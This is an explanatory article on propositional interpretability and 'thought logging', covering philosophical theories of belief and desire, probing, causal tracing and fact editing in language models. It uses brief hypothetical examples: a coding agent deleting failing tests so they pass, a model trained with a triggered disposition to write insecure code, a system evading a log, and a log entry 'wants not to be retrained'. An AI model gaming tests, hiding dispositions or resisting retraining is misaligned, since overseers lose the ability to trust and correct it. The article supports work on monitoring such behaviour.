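# Propositional interpretability and logging the beliefs and goals of AI systems

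## What a thought log is meant to record

Propositional interpretability is the project of working out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system believes, wants and intends by studying its internal computations. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, proposed it under that name in a draft paper of January 2025. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs, had mostly described the parts of a network, identifying which component does which job and which concepts it responds to. Chalmers wants them to also describe the whole system in the terms people use to describe one another. The concrete task he sets is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states. A second system would write this log from the first system's computations. Chalmers calls thought logging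 a central challenge in an abstract for one of his talks, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

If a neighbor takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, we can explain her action without knowing anything about her neurons. The same belief and desire could explain why another neighbor calls a taxi, even though the physical details differ. Chalmers thinks explanations of this kind will be useful for AI too, though he does not think they are the only good ones. An account of the algorithm will often predict a system's output better, but it may be too long for a person to follow, and it leaves out why the system acted. Someone overseeing an AI system mostly needs to know what it is trying to do and what it takes to be true. Chalmers considers a thought log one useful safety tool among others, since a sophisticated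 system might find ways to evade it.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, such as that it is hot outside, and it can be true or false. A French sentence and an English one can express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. The standard example is belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the attitude of taking something to be true. In this sense, the word doesn't imply doubt or long reflection. Someone can have several attitudes toward one proposition at once. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a trade-press summary of the proposal, gives the example of a person who believes that it is raining and wishes that it were not.

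Some attitudes come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome. An intention is closer to action than a desire is, since a person can want to learn Greek for years without ever intending to. A person can also suppose something without believing it, as when a chess player supposes that the opponent will take the bishop, works out what would follow, and then drops the supposition.

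These distinctions explain why a list of active concepts is not enough for a thought log. Suppose a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside a model. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever both concepts were active would also raise one for essays on the First World War. The list doesn't show how the concepts combine into a proposition. Even if the researcher recovered the proposition, they would still need to know the model's attitude toward it, because the model may represent that humans are killed as something it has read in the news, supposes for the plot of a novel, or aims to bring about. The Decoder gives an example about racial bias. A system that believes Black applicants are often denied loans is in a very different state from one that has the goal of denying them loans, but the same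 concepts could be active in both.

Philosophers also distinguish occurrent beliefs from dispositional, or standing, ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time she still has the belief, ready for use, but it is dispositional. Nearly everything a person believes at a given moment is dispositional.

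Philosophers have long disputed whether a machine can have any of these states, and Chalmers defines his terms so that the project doesn't depend on settling the dispute. A "generalized propositional attitude" is a belief-like or goal-like state whose definition does not require a mind, consciousness or content in the form of sentences. A thermostat qualifies because it has a target temperature and an internal measure of the current one, which together explain when the heating comes on. Chalmers uses related terms in the abstract for his February 2026 Selfridge Lecture at Lehigh University, where he describes language models as at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if an interpreter can make good sense of its behavior by treating it as having the belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. Quasi-beliefs are therefore defined by behavior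 alone, while a thought log would also draw on internal states, so the beliefs it records could in principle differ from a system's quasi-beliefs.

### What there is to read inside a language model

Most research that bears on thought logging concerns language models, and a few facts about their construction are enough to follow it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second component, usually a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their results to the vector that was already there. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some scaling steps,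 the stream at position *t* changes from layer *l* to the next like this:

$$x_{l+1,t} = x_{l,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream, *a* is what attention adds, and *m* is what the multilayer perceptron adds. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

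A network's weights determine what each component does. They are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. Its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, and the residual stream consists of activations. Weights correspond roughly to standing beliefs, and activations to occurrent ones. When a model is discussing chess, its weights would still let it name the capital of Australia, so that knowledge is a standing belief. Its estimate of the current position shows up in its activations. The match is imperfect because attention can reach back to activations from much earlier in the text. A fact that the model read several thousand tokens ago is neither simply stored in the weights nor clearly in use at the moment.

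Chalmers sorts the ways of studying such a system by what they examine. He first distinguishes interpretability from explainability, which aims to make decisions understandable to ordinary users. According to The Decoder's summary, interpretability work is behavioral if it studies only inputs and outputs, and mechanistic if it studies what happens between them. Mechanistic work can be algorithmic, identifying the procedure the network carries out, or representational, identifying what its internal states stand for. Representational work can cover only concepts, or also whole propositions and the system's attitudes toward them.

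A chess-playing network illustrates the differences. In a behavioral study, researchers would give it positions and record its moves. An algorithmic study might trace how certain attention components collect the squares that a bishop can reach. A study of concepts might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a queen is under threat. Propositional interpretability would have to establish that the network takes *this* queen to be under threat now, and that the network is trying to save the queen or is willing to give it up. Most published work in mechanistic interpretability has not taken that last step. The categories are less separate in practice than in theory, since evidence that a state represents something often comes from what the algorithm does with it.

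### The form of an entry

Chalmers took the idea of a thought log partly from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means. The answer is a list in which each entry gives the subject, the attitude (belief or desire), its degree, the time, and the proposition. Lewis identifies the proposition by a sentence together with a context of use, because a sentence such as "it is hot here" expresses different propositions in different places.

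Chalmers's own sample log is simpler. It has four lines and describes a system that is playing chess and considering a queen move to the square f8. Set out in columns close to Lewis's, it looks like this:

| Order | Attitude or event | Degree | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | not given | I win this game of chess |
| 2 | Judgment | credence 0.8 | If I move Qf8, I will win |
| 3 | Goal | not given | I move Qf8 |
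| 4 | Action | none | I move Qf8 |

This deliberately small example shows how a log is supposed to explain something. Lines 1 and 2 together explain line 3, because a system that wants an outcome will tend to do what it believes will bring that outcome about. Chalmers regards this principle as part of what believing and desiring are. The second "goal" is an intention in the sense given above, since the system has settled on the move. Line 4 records an event in the world, not an attitude, so anyone can check it against the board. That makes it useful for testing the log, since a log whose stated goals regularly failed to fit the actions beside them would be suspect.

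The sample gives no degree for either goal, though Lewis's format has a place for one. Lewis treats the zero and the unit of desire as arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Suppose the system assigns utility 1 to winning and 0 to losing, and has a credence of 0.8 that it will win with Qf8 and 0.6 that it will win with the best alternative. The expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so it plays Qf8. If it instead assigns 50 to winning and −10 to losing, the expected utilities become 38 and 26, and the choice is the same. Any rescaling of the form *u′* = *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, describes the same preferences. A logged utility of 50 therefore means nothing by itself, and a log that gave one system's goal a 50 and another's a 5 would not show that the first system cared more.

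A thought log also has to be written in some language. *Radical Interpretation* records Karl's attitudes twice, once in the interpreter's language and once in Karl's, and Lewis points out that the two records carry different information until the interpreter knows what Karl's sentences mean. A log for human readers has to be in a human language. Chalmers allows that a system may have attitudes toward propositions that neither the interpreter's language nor the system's can express, in which case the log would need new notation and might still capture them only imperfectly. For instance, a chess network could track a feature of positions that human players have no word for. An entry that used the nearest English word would then be slightly wrong, and readers could not detect the error from the entry itself.

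The word "I" in the chess log poses a problem, because a first-person belief may not have a proposition as its content. Lewis's postscript to *Radical Interpretation* withdraws his earlier description of the entries as propositional attitudes, because some of them are irreducibly first-personal. When Karl believes that he himself is a fool, Lewis says, the content is the property of being a fool, which Karl ascribes to himself, and not the proposition that Karl is a fool. If Karl had forgotten who he was, he might believe the first and deny the second. Similarly, a language model might read that a certain model will be retrained next week and not recognize the description as its own. A log that replaced every "I" with the system's name would erase this difference, although the two states could lead to quite different behavior. Lewis keeps first-person sentences in the record and reads them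 as expressing properties, and a thought log can do the same.

### What a log has to leave out

No log can be complete, because a system that believes a proposition *p* arguably also believes, at least dispositionally, that *p* or *q*, for every other proposition *q*. A system that believes Paris is in France would also believe that Paris is in France or there are at least two stars, that Paris is in France or there are at least three stars, and so on indefinitely. Chalmers suggests that a log could be limited to occurrent attitudes, such as active judgments, to the most significant attitudes on some scale, or to those that meet a criterion given in a user's query.

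The infinite list is in one way harmless, since a reader who sees *p* in a log can infer "*p* or *q*". Losing attitudes that cannot be inferred from the rest of the log is more serious, and each way of shortening the log risks this. Suppose training has left a model with a disposition to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A log of occurrent states would not show the disposition until the phrase appeared. Ranking attitudes by significance could leave it out, because the developer has to choose a measure of significance and so guess in advance where the trouble will be. Queries would find it only if someone thought to ask about it. A useful logger would probably need to combine a continuous record of active states with periodic searches through the dispositional ones, but Chalmers does not work out a design.

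The theory of computation sets another limit. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. If some of a system's attitudes depended on such facts, no logger could always get them right. This worry is fairly remote for a language model, because producing a single token takes a fixed number of steps, but it could matter for a system that runs indefinitely and calls other programs.

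Despite these limits, interpreting an AI system has one large advantage over interpreting a person. Lewis never thought that anybody would actually interpret Karl in this way, since nobody has the full physical facts about a person. The equivalent facts about an AI system are available: its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and training history. Chalmers calls the task of working out the system's attitudes from such facts computational interpretation. The advantage belongs mainly to people who have the weights, which for the strongest commercial models means the companies that made them. Even with all the numbers, someone still has to determine which of them amount to a belief.

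### Reasons, mechanisms and experience

A plain list of attitudes leaves out how they are connected, and Chalmers sketches some extensions. Reason logging would add a link from an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one contributed substantially to forming the later one. In the chess log, lines 1 and 2 would both link to line 3. A reader of the plain log infers these links without noticing, and could be wrong. The system might have chosen Qf8 because the move was common in its training games, while its judgment about winning formed separately and did not affect the choice.

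Mechanism logging would record which internal components were responsible for each attitude. This addresses the reasonable complaint that describing a network by its attitudes leaves out details that matter. For example, two networks might both believe that 13 times 17 is 221, but one has memorized the product and the other calculates it. Their logs for that question would be identical without a record of the mechanism, yet their answers might well differ on a product neither has encountered before. Chalmers expects reason logging to be most helpful to ordinary readers and mechanism logging to be most helpful to scientists.

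Chalmers also considers logging perception, which is difficult because an experience of a particular red may have a richer content than any sentence conveys. A log might have to use a mathematical specification of the color instead. Consciousness logging, a record of what the system consciously experiences, if it experiences anything, is harder still. Generalized attitudes are defined by what a state does, so there may be no gap between the computational facts and the attitude. There is a gap for consciousness, and Chalmers thinks that crossing it would take a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to experience, in addition to any method of interpretation. There is no agreed theory of this kind, but an ordinary thought log doesn't require one.

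### The state of the proposal

Chalmers's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a conference on interpretable AI and theories of content that he organized at New York University in February 2020. He gave talks on propositional interpretability in October 2024 and posted the paper in January 2025, describing it as a rough draft. Its footnotes say that a paragraph is missing and that he will add a section on methods of interpretation drawn from philosophy, and the conclusion is a heading with no text under it. The planned section is important because it was to cover representation theorems, among other things. These are results in decision theory that derive credences and utilities from a pattern of choices, and they are an obvious place to look for a way to fill in the "degree" column.

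He presented the material again on March 2, 2025, in an invited talk at the AAAI conference in Philadelphia. The abstract listed representation theorems as a topic along with the engineering methods. No revised or published version of the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. A July 2026 copy of Chalmers's publication list does not include it, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits his later draft on language models.

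The proposal is therefore closer to a specification than a finished theory. Chalmers writes that no broad, reliable technique for thought logging exists yet, and he expects the program to take several decades.

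## What makes an internal state a belief, a desire or an intention

A thought log needs a rule for attributing attitudes to a system based on the numbers it computes. When a chess-playing network computes a certain vector at a certain layer, the rule has to justify logging "believes that the queen is under threat" rather than "wants the queen to be under threat" or nothing at all. Philosophers worked on the human version of this problem decades before anyone tried to interpret a language model. They called it radical interpretation, where "radical" means that the interpreter starts with no knowledge of what the subject believes, wants or means.

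### From facts about a system to its attitudes

The name comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson's 1973 article *Radical Interpretation*. Lewis's paper about Karl was a reply with the same title. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes Davidson's project as solving for beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. This slightly understates the evidence Davidson uses. According to Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, it consists of the sentences that a speaker holds true, or prefers true, and the circumstances in which the speaker does so. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, although an interpreter can recognize it without knowing what the sentence means. If Karl assents to a string of sounds when it rains nearby, and rarely otherwise, the interpreter can guess that the string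 means that it is raining and that Karl believes this when he assents.

This guess only works if Karl is usually right about the weather. Davidson's interpreter assumes that he is, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* gives a more careful version, in which the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs we would have formed with his evidence and training, including the mistaken ones. Lewis adds a rationalization principle, which says that Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for his behavior, so that the act he performs is the one with the highest expected utility. Lewis uses "behavior" to mean raw movement, such as Karl's fingers following a certain path. Signing a check doesn't count, because that description already presupposes an intention. A language model's raw behavior is producing certain tokens, and "it refused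 the request" is already an interpretation of that behavior.

The physical facts that Lewis gives his interpreter include Karl's history and what Karl would do in other circumstances. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behavior, and then the meanings of Karl's words. He thought that a method modeled on Davidson's relied too heavily on language. Lewis's order is hard to follow with a language model, since nearly everything it does is produce text. Lewis also holds that a subject's beliefs normally show in what the subject is disposed to say, except when the subject has a special reason for deception or secrecy. A log meant to detect deception can't rely on this principle, because that would mean assuming the model has no such reason.

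Chalmers adds relevant facts about a system's environment to the computational facts, because the content of a state may depend on both. Lewis asked how the physical facts fix the mental ones, whereas Chalmers wants a procedure that someone can run. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later called his original problem "unduly individualistic", because Karl has others of his kind. This correction may matter for AI systems, but it is much less clear what an AI system's kind is. It might include every copy with the same weights, or every model from the same training run, and an interpreter who used facts about the kind would have to choose.

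### Information and use

Charity and rationalization help an interpreter choose a set of attitudes for the whole person, but they don't show which internal state carries which attitude. Chalmers turns to psychosemantics for that, the theory of what gives a mental or internal state its content. A complete psychosemantic theory, together with complete knowledge of a system and its surroundings, would in principle yield a thought log. Nobody has anything close to a complete theory, but most existing theories rely on one or both of two conditions.

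The information condition is that a state represents what it correlates with. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report Fred Dretske's strict version, in which a state carries the information that *p* only if the probability of *p*, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees carries the information that the room is at 30 degrees, provided that nothing else is heating or cooling the thermometer. If representing something only required carrying information about it, no state could represent something false. Dretske therefore ties content to learning. A state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period, so it can misrepresent things later. Jerry Fodor's causal theory instead holds that a state represents whatever typically causes it, while Ruth Millikan's teleological theory looks to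 the conditions under which evolution selected the state.

This choice affects which beliefs we would log for a trained network. Suppose a state in an email filter tracked spam during training but responds mostly to newsletters after deployment. If training determines the state's content, the log would record a false belief that a newsletter is spam. If present correlations determine it, the log would record the same activations as a true belief that the email is a newsletter.

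The use condition ties a state's content to how the system uses it, so a state is about cats if it drives cat-directed processing and behavior. Interpretivist theories, including Davidson's, assign whatever attitudes make the best sense of what the system does. On conceptual-role theories, content depends on inference, so a state means "and" partly because the system infers "*p*" from "*p* and *q*". The belief-desire-action principle, which connected the lines of the chess log, gives a use condition for desire. Roughly, a system desires *p* when it acts in ways that would bring *p* about if its beliefs were true. The two families of theories are not neatly divided. Chalmers lists Millikan with the information theorists, but Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, places her among those who emphasize the "consumer" of a representation, the part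 of the system that uses it.

Carrying information is not enough to make an internal state a belief. A researcher might be able to read from a model's activations how many words a user's sentence contains, even if nothing later in the computation depends on that number. The activations would carry this information as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. A log entry such as "believes that the sentence has eleven words" would explain nothing that the model does.

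Use has the opposite weakness, because the same action can fit different pairs of beliefs and desires. The neighbor who takes an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect a scorching day and want shade. Watching her for longer would rule out some pairs, but whether it would ever leave only one is disputed. An interpreter who learns that dark clouds caused the state that led her to take the umbrella has good reason to conclude that she expects rain. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, where use does better. He notes that theories increasingly appeal to both.

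Together the two conditions also help to separate belief from desire. A belief and a desire can both concern the proposition that the door is shut, but only the belief is supposed to track whether it is true. When somebody opens the door, the belief ought to disappear, while the desire ought to remain and lead the system to shut the door.

### Which technique tests which condition

Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford University, worked out how to test these conditions on a language model. Harding splits the model at some layer, so that the first part turns an input *s* into an activation *h(s)* and the second part turns *h(s)* into an output. On Harding's account, for the activations to represent a property *Z* of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, they have to carry information about *Z*, and the system has to use that information to perform its task.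 It also has to be possible for an activation to misrepresent *Z*.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, tests for information. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the property and the activations:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and *H(Z | h)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. A small error therefore guarantees that the activations carry a good deal of information about the property, but a large error doesn't show that they lack it, since a better probe might have succeeded.

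A researcher can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the activation that carries it. In Harding's example, the early language model BERT prefers "waves" to "wave" when completing the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose a researcher changes the activation so that probes can no longer tell which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This suggests that BERT was using the information about number, but the change may also have disrupted its analysis of which words belong together, and that might be the real cause. Harding therefore requires the intervention to leave the readings of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. This standard is demanding, as Harding admits, and in practice researchers can check only the properties they think of.

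The later layers don't contain the researcher's probe, and nobody knows exactly how they use the activation. Harding therefore requires an intervention to remove the information for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. For instance, if the later layers could only use a linear pattern, a complicated nonlinear probe would be a poor stand-in. Harding leaves open exactly which probes qualify.

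Testing for misrepresentation requires an intervention that corrects the activation. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, leaving everything else alone. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the suspicion was probably right. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches the techniques to the conditions in the same way, and concludes that experiments of this kind give preliminary evidence that models represent syntax.

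Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a particular task. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as something any adequate theory must allow for, not as a principle that determines content. Harding's test seems worth keeping for thought logging, whatever its place in the theory. A log that could only record true beliefs would be of little use, and correcting a state to see whether performance improves is one of the few ways to check an entry that records a false belief. The objection about tasks is more troublesome, because a general-purpose model performs many tasks and may use a state in only some of them.

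### Testing a candidate belief

A state can represent grammatical number without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. They want to find an internal marker of truth, a way the model tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and then uses the tag in selecting its output.

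They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs seem unsuitable. An experimenter can ask a person to announce a probability *x* for some claim, and then pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. For someone whose actual credence is *p*, the expected payment is

$$1 - p + 2px - x^2$$

This is largest when *x* equals *p*, so a person who wants money does best by being honest. A language model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that models have no clear preferences and do no long-term planning. That description is out of date, because models now work as agents that choose tools and carry out plans over many steps, so there is much more behavior to interpret than in 2024. The stronger reason to look inside models today is that their behavior might be misleading.

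Suppose researchers have found a direction in a model's activation space and can convert a sentence's position along it into a number between 0 and 1. The candidate belief is the model's state when it processes the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry". The following readings are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Reading |
|---|---|
| Umbrellas help keep people dry | 0.92 |
| Umbrellas do not help keep people dry | 0.11 |
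| Paris is in France | 0.97 |
| Umbrellas help keep people dry, and Paris is in France | 0.90 |

*Accuracy* means that the readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, and these readings are. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that it might be philosophically better to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given the evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs do more to explain success. But if a model's training text was systematically misleading, a readout that correctly reported its false beliefs would score badly. Even a direction with a perfect score might track "believed by most Westerners" or "easy to verify online" instead of "true", since these coincide on a test made up of well-established facts.

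*Coherence* concerns how the readings fit together. A sentence and its negation should have probabilities that sum to 1, and here the sum is 1.03. The probability of the conjunction can't exceed 0.92, the lower of its two parts, or fall below 0.92 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.89, so 0.90 is acceptable. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. These checks work even when nobody knows the answer. For example, the readings for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should sum to 1. One well-known kind of probe failed on coherence when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and its accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

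*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. The candidate would fail if truth lay in one direction for umbrellas and in the opposite direction for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein point to some evidence against strong uniformity in actual models, where the direction seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They describe this criterion as pragmatic, and it differs from the others in this respect. A model might keep track of what is true with a different scheme for each subject. That would make its states hard to log, but it is not obvious that they would count any less as beliefs.

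*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining, that the user doesn't want to get wet, and that the user can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. A model that had lost only this belief would be expected to recommend the newspaper, because it offers at least some protection. If the model recommended the apple or produced gibberish, the intervention would more likely have damaged something else. In their other example, researchers push "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsehood, and a model that has to choose the cheaper of two record players picks the one that costs $75.

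Use is the hardest criterion to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently. A belief therefore has no single correct effect to test for, as there is when a model uses grammatical number to choose a verb form.

A state that did well on all four criteria would deserve an entry giving the proposition and a credence of about 0.92, although the entry might still record only what the model accepts for the sake of a role. A log also has to follow the state over time, and the criteria offer little guidance on how to do that. The standard Bayesian rule is that a system which learns *E*, and nothing stronger, should adopt the credences it previously had conditional on *E*. Herrmann and Levinstein decline to require this until there are better ways of measuring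 how a model's beliefs change. When a model's answer varies with the wording of the prompt, Chalmers suggests treating the model like a person who half-believes something, and who makes different judgments on different occasions without having a stable belief. A log could still record each judgment with its time and context.

### Desires and intentions

The belief-desire-action principle gives a dispositional test for desire. A coding agent that fixes a bug, after which all the tests pass, may have wanted working code or only passing tests. Its action fits both desires, so the researcher changes its beliefs by letting it discover that it can also get all the tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail. If it deletes them, it may still have wanted working code, but that desire wasn't driving its behavior.

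The test has to distinguish goals from side effects. A thermostat that warms a room raises the gas bill just as reliably, but nobody would log the higher bill as a goal. To exclude it, we have to look at cases that separate the two results. The thermostat would still heat a cold room if the gas were free, and it wouldn't burn gas in a warm room, even though that would raise the bill.

Some philosophers think that a desire requires more than a disposition to act. Timothy Schroeder's survey of theories of desire describes a holistic view that combines the features on which rival theories rely. On this view, someone who desires an outcome tends to act for it, take pleasure in the prospect of it, notice things that bear on it and regard it as good, and a state counts as a desire if it has enough of these features. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use such a list to argue that language models have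 desires. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the broader argument as starting from the fact that models can answer questions and make suggestions. A thought log could adopt most of the list, since researchers can look for effects on attention and evaluation in a model's computations. Including pleasure would bring back the dispute about consciousness. A logger could drop it and look for more of the other features, but the log would then record something slightly different from what people ordinarily mean by desire.

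In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that an intention differs from even a strong desire because it involves commitment, in both action and reasoning. Someone who merely wants to take a Greek class can also want to join a choir that meets at the same time. Once she intends to take the class, she can no longer plan to join the choir. She has to work out how to get to class on Monday evenings, and she doesn't reopen the question every week unless something changes. Someone who intends to do something therefore tends to act on that intention, keep it without reconsidering, look for ways to carry it out, and rule out incompatible plans.

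These conditions suggest tests for an AI agent that has apparently decided to move a database to a new server. If it intends to do so, it should work out the necessary steps, such as making a backup, without being asked. It should reject an otherwise attractive change that would make the move impossible, and it should usually carry on if a slightly better option appears halfway through. A system that chose the best next action from scratch at every step might behave in much the same way until circumstances changed, without having any intention in Bratman's sense. In Chalmers's sample chess log, the move comes immediately after the goal of moving the queen, so there is hardly any time for these conditions to matter.

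### The objection that there is no mind to log

Some critics would reject all of these criteria because they think AI systems have no minds, and therefore nothing to log. John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His replies satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer running a program. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two islanders and learns to imitate them. When one islander asks for urgent help with a bear, the octopus can't offer anything useful because it has encountered only the form of the messages. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, objects that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences.

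Herrmann and Levinstein reply to Shanahan that he infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, but keeping track of the truth turned out to be a good way of doing so. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a system that keeps track of what the text is about. This shows only that models could have beliefs, and the tests are needed to determine whether they do.

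Goldstein and Levinstein go further and argue that language models do represent the world. They take five conditions from the main naturalistic theories, which explain representation in terms of physical processes:

- internal states carry information about the world;
- those states affect what the system does;
- the system reasons with them in familiar ways;
- the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent, as with colors or directions;
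- a selective process, such as training, produced them.

They find good evidence for each of the five conditions. They are more cautious about beliefs and desires in the full sense, because these also require stable dispositions to act. They consider the behavior of models in games suggestive but not decisive. They also set aside theories on which representation depends on conscious experience. Someone who holds such a theory, as Searle's defenders may, will find little reason in the five conditions to change their mind.

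Chalmers avoids this dispute by logging generalized attitudes. The man in Searle's room may understand nothing, but the room's states could still track things and guide its replies, which would be enough for them to count as generalized attitudes. Lewis would have objected, because he insists in *Radical Interpretation* that common sense defines belief and desire, and that bringing in scientific findings would change the subject. Chalmers is willing to adopt new categories if they explain more, even if that changes the subject.

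Bender and Koller's octopus argument is harder to dismiss in this way because it is about meaning, and an entry in a thought log needs a content whether or not the system has a mind. If nothing connects a model's "bear" state to bears, then "believes that a bear is coming" is the wrong entry. Chalmers answers that a language model can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world, and arguably inherits the meanings of the human language it uses. The information condition also helps answer the argument. What people write about bears depends in part on bears, so a state that a model acquires from their writing can carry information about bears indirectly.

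Chalmers distinguishes non-mentalistic interpretability, which relies on generalized attitudes, from mentalistic interpretability, which would use the same methods to find out whether a system has genuine beliefs and desires. The non-mentalistic project may be enough for predicting what a system will do, but its standard is very low. The thermostat meets it, although its reading could never satisfy the coherence criterion, because it can't combine "it is 60 degrees" with anything else. We therefore learn very little from finding that a system has generalized attitudes until we know how many it has and how they interact.

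The non-mentalistic project also gives up some inferences that readers will be inclined to make. If a person wants something and doesn't get it, we expect them to be disappointed, and perhaps to try again by different means. A generalized goal supports such expectations only as far as somebody has checked them in the system concerned. The same limit applies to moral conclusions. On one important view, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. If a log of genuine desires contained the entry "wants not to be retrained", that would be a reason to ask whether retraining harms the system. The same entry in a non-mentalistic log would not by itself be such a reason, just as a thermostat isn't harmed when an open window keeps the room from reaching its target temperature.

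## Testing for a belief chosen in advance

The simplest way to get an entry for a thought log is to choose a proposition first and then look inside the system for a state that carries it. Before 2025 researchers did this mainly by causal tracing and probing. In causal tracing they change activations and see which changes affect the model's answer, so the method relies on the use condition. Probing relies on the information condition. Since then, researchers have mostly asked whether the states they find still carry the proposition when the wording, the subject or the situation changes. They have traced some early failures to the probes rather than the models, and found other failures that the early tests missed.

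### Locating and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, being in the city of, and Paris. They say a model knows the fact if it continues a prompt giving the subject and the relation with the right object. For the Eiffel Tower, causal tracing would go as follows:

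1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save every activation. The model gives "Paris" a high probability.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower". The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, this time putting back one saved activation at one layer and one token, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.
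4. Do this for every layer and token, and note where the probability of "Paris" recovers most.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the normal runs and 8.47 percent in the noisy ones. Restoring the single most helpful activation at the last token of the subject raised the average to 19.5 percent, recovering about three-fifths of the loss. The most helpful layer varied from fact to fact, and restoring the same layer for every fact raised the average to 15.0 percent at best. The researchers concluded that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about a subject, and that attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

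To test this, they tried to change a stored fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix *W* in a middle layer as a lookup table. The table turns a key *k*, which stands for a subject, into a value *v*, which stands for what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they average the keys that the model computes for the tower in various contexts, and search for a value that makes "Rome" the likely continuation. Calling these *k*\* and *v*\*, they replace *W* with

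$$\hat W = W + \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where *C* summarizes how keys vary over ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by *k*\* shows that the new matrix returns exactly *v*\* for the tower. Among the matrices that do so, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least.

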